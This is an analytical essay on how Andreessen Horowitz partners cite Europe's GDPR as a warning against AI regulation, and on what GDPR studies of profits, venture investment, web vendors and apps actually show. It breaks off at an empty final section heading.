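# How Andreessen Horowitz uses Europe's GDPR in its case against AI regulation

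## What is the Little Tech Agenda, and how could regulation help large companies?

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) is a Californian venture capital firm that buys stakes in young technology companies and profits if a few of them grow large. Since 2023 its partners have campaigned against broad laws on artificial intelligence, arguing that such laws would burden startups most and so protect the large companies that startups hope to displace. They cite Europe as a precedent, particularly the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data.

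The GDPR became enforceable in May 2018. An organisation that handles personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person, needs a legal ground such as the person's consent or a contract. It must tell people what it does with their data, let them see and correct it, and in many cases delete it on request. It must report breaches that put people at risk, normally within 72 hours, and write an impact assessment before high-risk processing. The law also applies to companies outside Europe that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, so a ten-person startup in Texas that sells to customers in Germany has to comply. For the most serious violations, regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

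Marc Andreessen, who had co-founded the browser company Netscape, started the firm with Ben Horowitz in 2009. Three of their colleagues are important to the GDPR argument: Martin Casado, a general partner; Jai Ramaswamy, who has led the firm's legal and policy work; and Matt Perault, who became its head of AI policy in late 2024 after eight years at Facebook and several more running university centres on technology policy.

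### The argument of July 2024

*The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), published on 5 July 2024, is the best-known version of the case. Andreessen and Horowitz use "Little Tech" to mean technology startups, as opposed to the established companies, or incumbents, of Big Tech. They argue that a startup's only advantage is that it can start from scratch, since incumbents already have the brands, customers and money. A few startups succeed anyway and become incumbents. They then want to "pull the rope ladder up behind them", and they turn to government for help. Andreessen and Horowitz call this regulatory capture, in which incumbents obtain "a wall of laws and regulations" that new startups cannot climb. They say the result is monopolies and cartels enforced by the state. Without challengers, companies stop improving, productivity growth falls, and politics becomes a fight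 over how to divide an economy that no longer grows.

The last step in the argument is the weakest. As support, Andreessen and Horowitz note that American productivity growth is lower than before the 1970s and point to prices in health care, education and housing. Economists have proposed many causes for the productivity slowdown, and the essay doesn't distinguish the effect of regulatory capture from the effects of the others.

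The grievances behind the Little Tech Agenda don't fit the chain very well either. "The Little Tech Agenda" complains of regulators who press banks to drop disfavoured startups, of blocked acquisitions, and of a proposed tax on unrealised capital gains. It is hard to see which incumbent asked for those, and blocking an acquisition doesn't help the large company that wanted to buy the startup. The paper's explanation of why government has turned hostile is looser, attributing it partly to explicit decisions, partly to "inertial drift", and partly to the fact that startups do not show up in Washington the way big companies do.

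The essay never mentions GDPR. It mentions Europe once, near the end, where Andreessen and Horowitz want government to help American technology companies abroad "against a hostile China and a regulation-crazed EU". It presents the EU as an obstacle to American business and doesn't discuss how any European law affected European startups. The firm explicitly uses GDPR elsewhere, including in a remark by Casado and a September 2025 policy post.

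### Capture and compliance cost

The claim that regulation helps large companies can mean two things. Incumbents may seek rules because the rules will hurt their rivals. Or lawmakers may write rules in good faith, without incumbents asking for them, and the cost of complying may still fall hardest on small companies.

The firm has long argued that regulation can protect established companies from competition. In a16z's *How ‘Regulatory Capture’ Benefits Incumbents… and Hurts Consumers* (2014), Andreessen applied this argument to Utah's attempt to ban Zenefits, a startup in which the firm had invested. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) applied it to AI, using an analogy that the economist Bruce Yandle had coined forty years earlier. Baptists supported the prohibition of alcohol because they thought drink was ruining society, while bootleggers supported it because they made fortunes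 selling alcohol illegally. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI may destroy humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation created a small cartel of approved vendors, protected from startups and from open-source software, which anyone can copy and modify.

A month later Andreessen was blunter. "Big companies basically want a government-protected cartel," he said on one of the firm's podcasts (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*). His example was the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 crisis. He said that lawyers and lobbyists had largely written it and that the giant banks came out as dominant as before. Confino agreed that the same banks still dominate. But this is weak evidence that the law preserved their dominance, since they might have stayed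 on top without it. When Confino asked which "big companies" Andreessen had in mind for AI, the firm's spokesperson declined to give examples.

Some leading AI executives asked Congress for regulation in 2023. Their requests are equally consistent with the bootlegger theory and with sincere worry, which Andreessen's own category of Baptists allows for. Showing regulatory capture would require evidence of who drafted a rule, who lobbied for which clause, and what they expected to gain.

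Perault mostly makes the other argument. In *Matt Perault on the Little Tech Agenda* (2025), a podcast by Frazier, Perault and Patja, he said that the costs of complying with laws on developing technology affect large and small companies differently. Facebook's policy team grew from one or two dozen people when he arrived to several hundred, while some companies in the firm's portfolio have no lawyer at all. Perault also described a human rights assessment he took part in at Facebook. Besides the expense of the auditor's fee, employees had to spend time setting up meetings, finding documents and explaining the company's procedures to the auditor. He guessed that at most companies somebody spends a sizeable share of the job just managing the audit. At a startup, that person is probably an engineer who would otherwise be building the product.

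The compliance-cost and capture arguments overlap, because the barrier that Andreessen's bootleggers want consists largely of compliance costs, the "fleets of lawyers" and checklists of the 2023 interview. But they require different evidence. Research on GDPR mostly compares markets before and after May 2018. It can show how the law affected companies of different sizes, but the results would look much the same whether or not an incumbent had wanted the law. GDPR therefore provides evidence mainly about compliance costs and little about capture. In February 2025, Perault said in the Technology Policy Institute's *Little Tech, Big Challenges* (2025) that there had been relatively little research on GDPR for so big a policy.

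Invented figures can illustrate the cost argument. Suppose a law costs every company $500,000 a year. That is 10% of revenue for a company that brings in $5 million a year, but 0.01% for one that brings in $5 billion.

Real costs are rarely all fixed. If each company also spends 1% of its revenue on duties that grow with the business, such as answering customers' requests for their data, the burdens become 11% and 1.01% of revenue, and the ratio drops from a thousand to about eleven. The small company is still much worse off, but how much worse depends heavily on the fixed share of the costs, so anyone using the argument needs to know that share. GDPR's ceiling on fines is also higher relative to revenue for small companies. For companies with revenue below €500 million, the ceiling is €20 million, so a company with revenue of €5 million faces a theoretical maximum of four times its revenue,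 although the law also requires regulators to keep each fine proportionate.

None of this proves entrenchment, a lasting gain in an incumbent's position. A startup with high margins or patient investors may absorb the 10%. A software vendor may sell compliance as a cheap subscription, which turns much of the fixed cost into a small variable one. The large company may have more to lose in other ways, because it holds more data and attracts more attention from regulators. Profits alone also don't show whether a law has entrenched an incumbent, because its profits can fall while its rivals' fall further and its market share grows.

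Testing whether GDPR helped large companies requires data on whether fewer companies entered the market after the law, whether small companies left at a higher rate than large ones, and whether the leaders' market share rose and stayed up. Each of these changes has to be compared with what happened in similar markets that the law did not affect. Perault himself says that most of the companies his firm invests in fail anyway, so a count of startups that failed after 2018 is not evidence of GDPR's effect unless we know how many would have failed without it.

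### What regulation the firm accepts

The firm's rule for AI policy is "regulate use, do not regulate development". On a16z's *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, a podcast from about September 2025, Perault complained that people hear only "do not regulate". Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, said he could not think of any example across the portfolio where the firm was arguing for zero regulation.

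Regulating use, in this sense, means going after people who use AI to break consumer protection, civil rights or criminal law. Regulating development means putting duties on whoever builds a model, before anyone has done harm with it. The ideas Perault opposes include licences, audits, impact assessments, complicated transparency rules, and disclosures that apply once training passes a set amount of computing power. Colorado's AI law requires companies to work out whether their use of AI is high-risk and, if so, to take steps such as assessing its impact. Perault preferred an alternative that legislators considered during a special session in 2025, which would simply have stated that using AI to violate the state's anti-discrimination law is illegal. He said the alternative "goes straight at it", while an impact assessment might or might not reduce bias.

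The firm accepts more regulation than the slogan suggests. Perault wants enforcement agencies to have more money and technical training, and wants the law to make clear that "the AI did it" is no defence. He told the Technology Policy Institute that narrow new laws would be appropriate where existing law has gaps, though he did not think anyone had yet shown such gaps. On the a16z podcast he went a little further, saying that policy will probably go beyond existing law and citing Casado's view that lawmakers should respond when AI adds a new risk. He also said that Congress, not the states, should lead on governing AI development, which is somewhat at odds with a rule that nobody should regulate models.

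Critics often object that rules on use apply only after the damage is done. Perault answered that law generally works this way, and he likened advance checks on AI to surveillance of people who might commit a crime. The comparison is weak because governments test medicines and aircraft before they are sold, even though they don't require citizens to have a license to go outside. The two sides disagree mostly about whether AI models should be treated like citizens or like aircraft, and the slogan presupposes an answer.

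### Who is making the argument

Dave Karpf, who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, replied to the agenda within a week in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024), calling it "just a VC wish list". He counted nearly $50 million that the firm had put into political action committees, most of it for a crypto group. He also matched the firm's policies to its holdings. It owns stakes in crypto companies and AI startups, and it wants crypto to regulate itself and government to leave AI alone. Karpf wrote that the firm opposes Big Tech when Big Tech competes with its startups but is happy to have Big Tech buy them.

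The agenda itself supports that last point, since it lists blocked acquisitions among its complaints. Andreessen also has a large personal tie to an incumbent. He invested early in Facebook, now Meta, and has been on its board since 2008. Shareholders re-elected him on 27 May 2026 to serve until the next annual meeting, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). In August 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *Andreessen Horowitz DOJ probe* that the US Justice Department was investigating whether the firm's partners sit on the boards of competing AI companies. An investigation does not establish that they do, but it is an odd position for a firm that presents itself as the champion of competition.

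On 1 November 2024 the firm's two founders published a joint statement, *AI for Startups*, with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its president, Brad Smith (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024). They asked for rules aimed at the application and misuse of AI, and for no regulation unless its benefits outweigh its costs, including the burden on startups. This is awkward for the claim that incumbents want regulation to shut out competitors, because Microsoft is one of the largest incumbents and it opposed new barriers. Perault's explanation is that big companies pushed for licensing at first while small ones worried about it, and that their positions later converged. That may well be right, but it means that capture has to be established bill by bill and can't be assumed of large companies in general.

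The firm answers the charge of self-interest by saying that it wants a level playing field and no favours. Perault told the Technology Policy Institute that the firm wants no handout for small companies, and he said on the a16z podcast that it judges proposals on their merits, whether or not Big Tech likes them. He also argued that funds with a ten-year life gain nothing from a market full of scams, since the investors get paid only if people still trust the products years later. "No favours" is a little too strong, because Perault has spoken well of government help with startups' computing costs and access to data, and the firm and Microsoft, in their joint statement, asked government to change its purchasing so that more startups could sell to it. Such help would go to startups in general, including those backed by the firm's rivals.

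Perault is open about the firm's financial interest. He described part of his job as representing the portfolio, and conceded that a venture capital firm is "a strange voice" for little tech, while asking who else would speak for it. This interest does not make the cost argument false, since half a million dollars is 10% of five million regardless of who makes the argument. But it should affect how much readers trust the firm's choice of evidence, including which laws it holds up as warnings, which studies it quotes, and what it leaves out. Asked whether his employer would want to study the effects of different rules, Perault said the firm would be more effective "marshaling evidence to support the ideas we have". Because that is an advocate's approach to evidence, there is good reason to read the GDPR studies themselves.

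## Where has the firm cited GDPR, and what for?

On 12 April 2018, six weeks before GDPR became enforceable, Andreessen Horowitz released *What to Know about GDPR*, a podcast with Steven Sinofsky, one of its board partners, and Lisa Hawke, who ran security and compliance at Everlaw, a company in which the firm had invested. Hawke and Sinofsky (2018) argued that the law "may give startups an edge over bigger companies" and open up opportunities. They granted that startups have fewer resources, but said that startups are also more flexible and could do some easy things immediately and on their own if they were willing to put in the work.

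The idea has some merit. A company that has collected customer records for twenty years may hold them in dozens of systems, and it has to find every copy of a person's data before it can delete them all. A startup can build its database with deletion in mind, which is roughly what Hawke meant by "privacy by design". Six years later, in the Little Tech Agenda, Andreessen and Horowitz also treated the freedom to start from scratch as a startup's great advantage, but they saw regulation as a threat to it.

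New research doesn't seem to have prompted the firm's shift on GDPR. The firm was using GDPR as a warning by August 2024 without citing any research, and six months later Perault was still saying that there had been relatively little. Research published after 2018 could justify a shift, though, and the figures the firm quoted in 2025 do count against what Hawke and Sinofsky expected. Nobody at the firm seems to have explained the shift in public. It may not be a change in anyone's opinion, since the speakers in 2018 were a board partner and a portfolio company's executive, and the later ones were a general partner and the policy staff. The firm was also trying to stop a bill in 2024, whereas in 2018 GDPR was coming whatever the firm thought of it, and founders needed advice on living with it.

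### Casado on California's SB 1047

That bill was California's SB 1047, which would have placed safety duties and possible liability on developers of AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The legislature passed it at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. Casado, one of its most active opponents, discussed it on Sriram Krishnan's podcast *SB 1047 passes the CA house*. Krishnan was Casado's colleague at the firm and said at the start that he thought the bill was harmful.

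When Krishnan asked where the bill had come from, Casado answered that "California wants to be the EU when it comes to tech policy" and gave GDPR as the example. He said GDPR was "probably the best thing that could ever happen" to the social networking monopolies, because it suddenly made it hard for startups to compete.

Casado cited no study and named no startup that GDPR had hurt, and Krishnan moved on to another question. The claim could still be right. TikTok is the obvious test case, because it became a serious rival to Facebook and Instagram in Europe after GDPR took effect. Its owner, ByteDance, was already a very large company by then, so TikTok's success doesn't refute a claim about startups, but the incumbents were evidently less safe than Casado suggested. The biggest of them is Meta, so if Casado is right, a law that his firm deplores greatly helped a company on whose board the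 firm's co-founder, Andreessen, sits.

Later in the interview Casado said that Meta had decided against releasing models in the EU because of legislation similar to SB 1047. He didn't contradict himself, because a company can gain from one European law and lose from another, or gain and lose from the same one. But "good for the monopolies" oversimplifies how European regulation affects Meta.

His other claim, that California copies Europe, is partly right. California passed its own consumer privacy law in June 2018, a month after GDPR became enforceable, but it did not copy GDPR wholesale. The California law exempts businesses with revenue below $25 million a year unless they handle large amounts of personal data or make most of their money by selling it. The firm now asks for this kind of exemption for small companies. Casado also said in the same answer that the drafters of SB 1047 had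 mimicked an executive order by President Biden, so by his account the bill had an American model as well as a European one.

He thought Europe's approach to AI was "not working" either. If he meant the EU AI Act, which sets duties for AI systems according to their risk, he was judging it early. The Act had entered into force on 1 August 2024, and none of its obligations applied until February 2025.

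The firm had already made a formal case against SB 1047 without citing GDPR. On 2 August 2024, a16z (2024) sent the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, a fourteen-page letter signed by Ramaswamy. He compared the bill with the EU's AI Act instead, writing that SB 1047 followed the Act in significant ways, such as its ambiguous definition of AI. He also warned that developers might cut California off, citing recent announcements by Apple and Meta that they would withhold AI models from the EU because of its regulations.

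Ramaswamy's footnote on Apple cites a news story about the EU's "big tech law", the Digital Markets Act. That Act puts duties on a handful of the largest platforms, partly to give smaller competitors a chance, so it is a strange law to cite in an argument about burdens on startups. Ramaswamy also didn't say which European rules had put Meta off, so the Meta example can't count as evidence about GDPR or the AI Act.

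### "The GDPR of AI"

In mid-2025 Perault appeared on The Cognitive Revolution, a podcast whose network the firm had recently bought, in an episode titled *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*. The host, Nathan Labenz, who was more worried about AI than Perault was, asked whether some safety rules could come with an expiry date. "Nobody wants the GDPR of AI," Labenz said, meaning rules that nobody can get rid of later. Perault replied that many lawmakers did seem to want it, judging by their proposals. He then called the EU AI Act Europe's "AI-oriented version of the GDPR".

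Labenz used GDPR to make a point about permanence, but Perault went on to talk about comprehensive laws, and said that the governments that had passed them were reconsidering. He had seen a report that the EU was considering a pause in implementing the AI Act, and Colorado's governor had endorsed a federal moratorium that would have stopped him from enforcing his own state's law. Perault was fairly open to Labenz's proposal, though he said that even temporary rules are a burden, like making a runner wear a 20-pound backpack for the first mile.

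The EU later amended the Act to postpone its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in *The National Law Review* (2026). Perault was right that Europe was hesitating. But governments postpone laws for many reasons, and the delay doesn't show whether the Act would have favoured large companies.

Earlier in the interview, Perault had argued that AI rules could entrench the leading companies, but he didn't use GDPR as an example. He worried about bills that would cover only the five or ten companies at the frontier, because he thought such rules would help keep the number that low. The result would be "a regulated monopoly", and his precedent was American telecommunications, where the government had at one point explicitly granted a monopoly. Telecommunications is arguably the better comparison here, because GDPR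 applies to companies of nearly every size.

These remarks and those of Casado and Ramaswamy are most of what the firm's people have said about the AI Act. a16z collects its submissions to government agencies on its *Policy & Regulation* page, but no submission to the EU on the AI Act appears to be public.

### A number for the courts

The firm first cited figures about GDPR on 2 September 2025, in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025). Perault and Ramaswamy argued that several state AI laws and bills might be unconstitutional. Their main examples were Colorado's AI law, a California bill called AB 1018 and New York's RAISE Act. They wrote of "Europe's privacy law" and never used the name GDPR, so searching the firm's website for "GDPR" will miss its most substantial use of the law.

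Their argument depends on a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states, and courts have long read this as also limiting what the states may do, even where Congress has passed no law. A state may not discriminate against businesses from other states. It also may not regulate conduct that happens wholly outside its borders, although lawyers disagree about whether this second rule still stands on its own. Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), courts also strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

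That is hard to prove. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, wherever the farm was. Farmers could change all their operations, keep a separate line for California, or stop selling there. The Court also held that compliance costs were not enough by themselves, at least where farmers could pass some of them on to customers. Perault and Ramaswamy answer that AI developers have fewer options, because someone who releases an open-source model can't keep it out of New York, and a company that gives its product away can't raise its price to cover the costs.

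In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, a16z called the burdens "tremendous" and the benefits to California "essentially nil", but did not put a number on the burdens. To show that the burden of regulation was large, Perault and Ramaswamy later cited a study which found that small companies' profits fell by 12% after GDPR, against less than 5% for large companies. They also quoted the researchers' remark that large technology companies were relatively unaffected.

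None of the three measures had yet cost AI companies anything to comply with. AB 1018 was still a bill, the RAISE Act was waiting for the governor's signature, and Colorado had delayed its law. The firm therefore had no record of actual costs, and it turned to GDPR, an older law it regarded as similar in covering a whole industry and working through procedures. The study supplies the post's only measured comparison of small and large companies. The rest of the post's evidence on competition consists of reasoning and quotations, such as the writer Jennifer Pahlka's line that "paperwork favors the powerful".

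The figures also help with the difficulty that *Ross* created. If compliance costs alone are not enough, a challenger has to show some wider harm. Perault and Ramaswamy suggest that AI rules may cause such harm by weakening competition, which means worse products and higher prices for customers in every state. They cite the GDPR study to support the claim about competition.

The study has gaps as evidence for a constitutional challenge. The doctrine is about commerce between states, whereas the study compares small companies with large ones. A costly California law would presumably hurt a small developer in San Francisco about as much as one in Austin. The Supreme Court also held in *Exxon v. Governor of Maryland* (1978) that the clause protects the interstate market, not particular companies in it, so a law that shifts profits from small companies to large ones doesn't fail for that reason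 alone. Perault and Ramaswamy would have to show that the market as a whole suffers, and a fall in profits is only indirect evidence of that.

The 12% figure also measures the costs of GDPR, a European privacy law, rather than those of the AI bills. In *Ross*, the four justices who sided with the pork producers on the burden cited an estimate for the challenged law itself, a 9.2% cost increase worth roughly $290 million to $350 million in total. Because *Pike* is a balancing test, a court would also consider the benefits. The study's profit figures don't measure those for GDPR, and the firm says of the AI bills that there is no clear link between paperwork of this kind and safety.

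Directly after the profit figures, Perault and Ramaswamy turn from costs to regulatory capture. They write that protectionist motives may lead some groups to push for such laws, because the laws weaken competition. The figures can't support this claim about motives, because they don't show who lobbied for GDPR.

### Other precedents

Much of the firm's case against AI regulation doesn't mention GDPR. In 2023, Andreessen argued from American history, citing the bootleggers of Prohibition and the banks after Dodd-Frank. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, from that summer, he complained that "hysterical" fears about AI had reached Washington and Brussels and were producing demands for regulation. He also said that we would be much poorer if the precautionary principle had been applied to fire or the microchip. He didn't bring up GDPR in his discussion of AI there,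 even though he mentioned Brussels.

The firm has focused on other issues in its submissions to governments. In a16z's *written evidence on Large Language Models*, submitted to a House of Lords committee, it defended open-source software, arguing in part that it frees academics from the restrictions of commercial licences. When the White House asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan in March 2025, the firm treated China as the main rival. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) summarised the firm's response in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*. They made the usual argument about compliance costs and didn't mention Europe. They compared AI to computers, saying that the law forbids using a computer to hurt somebody but doesn't dictate how to build one.

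Horowitz and Andreessen also recorded an episode on the Little Tech Agenda, *Trump Vs. Biden*, in July 2024. The firm's summary lists the episode's subjects as crypto, AI, tax and the presidential election, and does not mention GDPR (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024).

Two days after the Commerce Clause post, McCune (2025) argued in *The Precautionary Empire* that broad technology laws entrench the largest companies, and he criticised two of the same state bills. He didn't use his colleagues' recent European statistic and took his precedent from banking instead. More than a thousand small community banks have closed since Dodd-Frank, he wrote, while the biggest institutions got bigger. This argument has the same weakness as Andreessen's version, since the number of American banks had been falling for decades before 2010. But McCune's choice of precedent does suggest that the firm's belief about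 regulation doesn't depend on GDPR.

In 2026 the firm's emphasis shifted again. In the January podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?* (a16z, 2026), its partners argued that uncertainty about regulation hurts startups more than regulation itself does, and that this uncertainty was giving China an advantage in open-source AI. GDPR fits that complaint poorly, because its text has been settled since 2016, although regulators and courts still dispute its meaning. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* has nine headings, from punishing harmful uses to modernising government, and none concerns Europe. In April, Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) wrote in *The Evidence Gap* that judges rarely have the cost data they need to apply *Pike*, but they did not repeat the GDPR figures.

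### Slogan, warning and evidence

Casado's line about the monopolies is only a slogan without figures on entry and market shares in social networking, and he gave none. When he said that California wants to be the EU, and when Perault said that lawmakers want a GDPR of AI, they were warning against imitation. The strength of that warning depends on how similar the bills are to GDPR, but neither Casado nor Perault compared any provisions. Only Perault and Ramaswamy have used GDPR as numerical evidence, and they relied on a single study. Other economists have studied GDPR's effects on small companies, and some of their results would help the firm's argument, but the firm hasn't cited them.

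## What do the GDPR studies show?

### The source of the 12%

Perault and Ramaswamy quoted a remark that large technology companies were "relatively unaffected" by GDPR. The remark matches the abstract of *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, an Oxford working paper by Chen, Frey and Presidente (January 2022). The percentages Perault and Ramaswamy gave also match the paper's results, but only those for technology companies.

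Chen and colleagues used company accounts for 2011 to 2020 from ORBIS, a commercial database. They studied only companies that patent, and about 392,000 of these, in 61 countries, had complete enough records. The accounts don't show how much each company sold in Europe, so the researchers used trade tables to calculate the share of output that each industry in each country sold to the EU in 2010, and assigned each company the share for its industry and country. They then tested whether profits from 2018 onward fell more at companies with higher shares. They controlled for permanent differences between companies and for anything that affected a whole sector of a country's economy in a given year.

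Profits fell by roughly 1.25% for every extra percentage point of output sold to the EU. Multiplying that by the average share of 6.5% gives the paper's headline result, an 8% fall in profits. The same calculation gives a 2% fall in sales. The 8% is the gap the model predicts between a company with average exposure to Europe and a company with none, not an observed fall in the average company's profits.

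The 12% figure is for technology companies with fewer than 500 employees. The paper describes their loss as almost double the average, and its coefficients imply a fall of about 12.1%, compared with 4.6% for larger technology companies. The 4.6% is presumably the source of Andreessen Horowitz's "less than 5%", and it is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between small and large technology companies is statistically significant but imprecisely estimated, with a 95% range of about 1 to 14 percentage points.

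Across all industries, small companies lost only about one percentage point more than large ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The 12% is therefore wrong as a statement about small companies in general. The firm had a reason to pick that number, since technology companies are the relevant group for an argument about AI startups, but it should have said which companies the number describes.

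The study's sample also includes few companies that a venture capitalist would call startups. It counts a software company with 450 employees as small, and ORBIS over-represents large, old and productive companies. The sample doesn't include the kind of company Perault worries about, which has ten people, no patents and no lawyer.

One of the paper's own checks raises a further doubt. Chen and colleagues reran their analysis as if the law had started in 2016 and found a slightly bigger effect than with the true date. They put this down to companies preparing early, since the EU passed GDPR in April 2016. That is plausible, but Britain voted to leave the EU two months later, and companies that sold heavily to Europe could have lost profits for that reason as well. The fall in profits did hold up in several tests for unrelated European shocks, though the fall in sales mostly didn't.

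### The 2024 version

The paper changed a good deal before *Economic Inquiry* published it. In the published version, *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Frey and Presidente (2024) dropped EU companies because trouble in the European economy would affect them directly. They also counted only sales to European consumers, since GDPR protects personal data and has less bearing on trade between businesses. That left 276,638 companies in 31 countries.

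Under the new method, the effect across all industries was no longer statistically significant for profits or sales. This result does not support the 2022 finding that GDPR had hurt exposed companies in general, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a real loss. Frey and Presidente did find a 2.1% fall in profits, and no change in sales, among about 23,600 companies in information and communication, a sector that includes publishers, broadcasters and telephone companies as well as software.

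The 8% and 2.1% figures measure different things, so they don't show that the damage shrank. The 8% figure, from 2022, is the effect at average exposure. The 2.1% figure, from 2024, is the effect of raising exposure by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely exposure varies between industries. Suppose that each percentage point of European sales reduces a company's profits by 1%. If average exposure is six points and the standard deviation is two, the 2022 method gives a 6% loss and the 2024 method gives 2%, from the same relationship. The samples and the definitions of exposure also differ.

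The loss may have been brief. Frey and Presidente varied the assumed start date year by year and found a significant effect beginning in 2017 and none from 2019. They think most of the cost was one-off spending, such as new IT systems. This is consistent with the rise in non-recurring expenses but not in ordinary operating expenses. Wage bills also rose, which fits that explanation less well because a company has to pay its data protection officer every year. The later data are also sparse, with half the usual number of observations for 2019 and almost none for 2020, so a fading effect and a lack of data could look much alike.

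On company size, the result depends on the yardstick. Frey and Presidente called a company large if it was above its country's average, and tried three measures:

| Measure of size | Effect on profits, small against large |
|---|---|
| Sales | No difference |
| Employees | Loss about two percentage points greater for small companies |
| Total assets | Significant loss for small companies, none detectable for large ones |

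The assets result is weaker than it looks, since finding an effect in one group but not in another doesn't establish that the groups differ. Frey and Presidente still conclude that smaller companies suffered more, but they caution readers about the size results because the sample is heavily skewed towards big companies. They also say they do not necessarily interpret the link between GDPR and profits as causal. This version of the paper had been out for about eighteen months when the firm published the 2022 figures.

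Each version of the study is evidence about costs. ORBIS can't reliably show which companies entered or left a market, because companies also appear in the database and drop out of it as its coverage changes. The 2022 paper does say that large technology companies gained market share from small ones, but this finding comes from other economists' work on web technology.

Other research on costs reaches similar conclusions and suggests that some of the costs lasted. According to MIT Sloan, the economist Mert Demirer and colleagues found that GDPR raised the cost of storing data by roughly 20% on average, and that it worked like a 25% tax on the smallest companies in their sample. Two years after the law took effect, European companies were storing 26% less data than American ones, according to Silicon Continent, a newsletter on the European economy. The difference between 25% and the 20% average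 is a real but modest disadvantage for the smallest companies. It is much smaller than a purely fixed cost would create, because companies that store less data pay less.

### Fewer deals for European startups

Many technology startups can't grow without venture capital, so research on it bears more directly on market entry. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. It found 17.6% fewer weekly deals in the EU than expected from the American trend, but it had only about four months of data after that date.

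In the published version, which covers January 2014 to April 2019, the drop in monthly deals is 26.1%, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The drop was about 30% for companies up to three years old and about 31% for those most dependent on data. It was larger in the first six months after the GDPR took effect, and part of it persisted through the next six months, at which point the data end.

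A comparison with the United States can exaggerate the damage. If an investor backs a company in Boston instead of one in Berlin, the gap widens by two deals, although Europe has lost only one. The economists got similar results when they compared Europe with the rest of the world, excluding the United States, so this shift probably doesn't explain the whole difference. American startups with European customers also had to comply, which would make the law's effect look smaller than it was.

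A follow-up by Jia, Jin and colleagues, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (2025), examined where the money came from. Using 97,717 deals from 2014 to 2019, they found that EU deals led by American investors fell by 20.6% relative to the comparison group. Deals involving American investors were down by as much as 26% in the first ten months and by about 15% at the end of 2019. Some American investors stayed in Europe by joining deals led by European investors, which offset part of the decline.

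European investors probably pulled back too, though less than the Americans. The paper's introduction reports a 13% fall in EU deals led by European investors and calls it statistically insignificant, and NBER's summary for general readers, *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), repeats this. But the results table marks the fall as significant at the 10% level, and it narrowly misses the stricter 5% level. Deals with only European investors fell by about 9%, which is significant at the 5% level.

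The latest revision, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), has a better design. It compares industries that depend heavily on data with those that don't, within both Europe and the United States, so a slump that hit all European startups equally would cancel out. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% in relative terms.

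These findings are better evidence for the firm's argument than the profit figures it chose, and they concern investors much like Andreessen Horowitz. Less money for companies under three years old should mean fewer challengers a few years later. But the studies compare European startups with startups elsewhere, not with Google or Meta. They show that GDPR made it harder to fund a new company in Europe. They don't show whether incumbents became safer, which depends on whether the companies that went unfunded would have threatened them and whether challengers from outside Europe took their place.

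### Market share among web vendors

Direct evidence on market share concerns the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. A typical website loads code from many such vendors, and much of that code collects data about visitors. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), by Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, tracks the vendors used by more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after GDPR became enforceable, the websites' use of vendors fell by 15% for visitors in the EU. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, and concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%.

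The largest vendor's market share can rise even if no vendor wins a customer. In a hypothetical market, one vendor has 60 of 100 contracts and forty others have one each. If websites cancel fifteen of the small vendors' contracts, the leader's share rises from 60% to 71%, though it still has 60 contracts.

Christian Peukert and colleagues found much the same in *Regulatory spillovers and data governance* (2022), which followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the deadline to six months after. Nearly every vendor lost business, but Google lost proportionately less and so gained share in advertising and analytics.

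These two studies come closest to showing entrenchment, because they measure an incumbent's position against its smaller rivals. But entrenchment has to last, and Johnson and colleagues found that the overall changes in vendor use and concentration had faded by the end of 2018. The effect persisted only in advertising. That finding is narrower than Casado's claim that GDPR was a gift to the social networking monopolies, and it concerns a different market, though Google and Meta both earn most of their money from advertising.

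### Apps that left and apps that never came

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, tracked 4.1 million apps on the Google Play store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store around the time GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters.

If GDPR caused even a good part of this, it is strong evidence that the law discouraged entry. But the store is worldwide and GDPR reaches any app with European users, so there is no obvious group of unaffected apps to compare with. The effects of any change Google made to its own rules in 2018 would also be hard to separate from those of the law. The exits are hard to interpret too, because an app abandoned years ago counts as much as one with a million users, and removing it does the public very little harm. The missing new apps matter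 more, because some of them might have become popular.

Even so, app counts don't measure entrenchment, because large companies publish apps too and the counts don't show whether the leading apps gained users at the expense of small ones. The app study provides evidence on entry and the vendor studies provide evidence on market share, but they cover different markets, and the app data stop about a year and a half after the deadline.

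### Did weak enforcement help the large companies?

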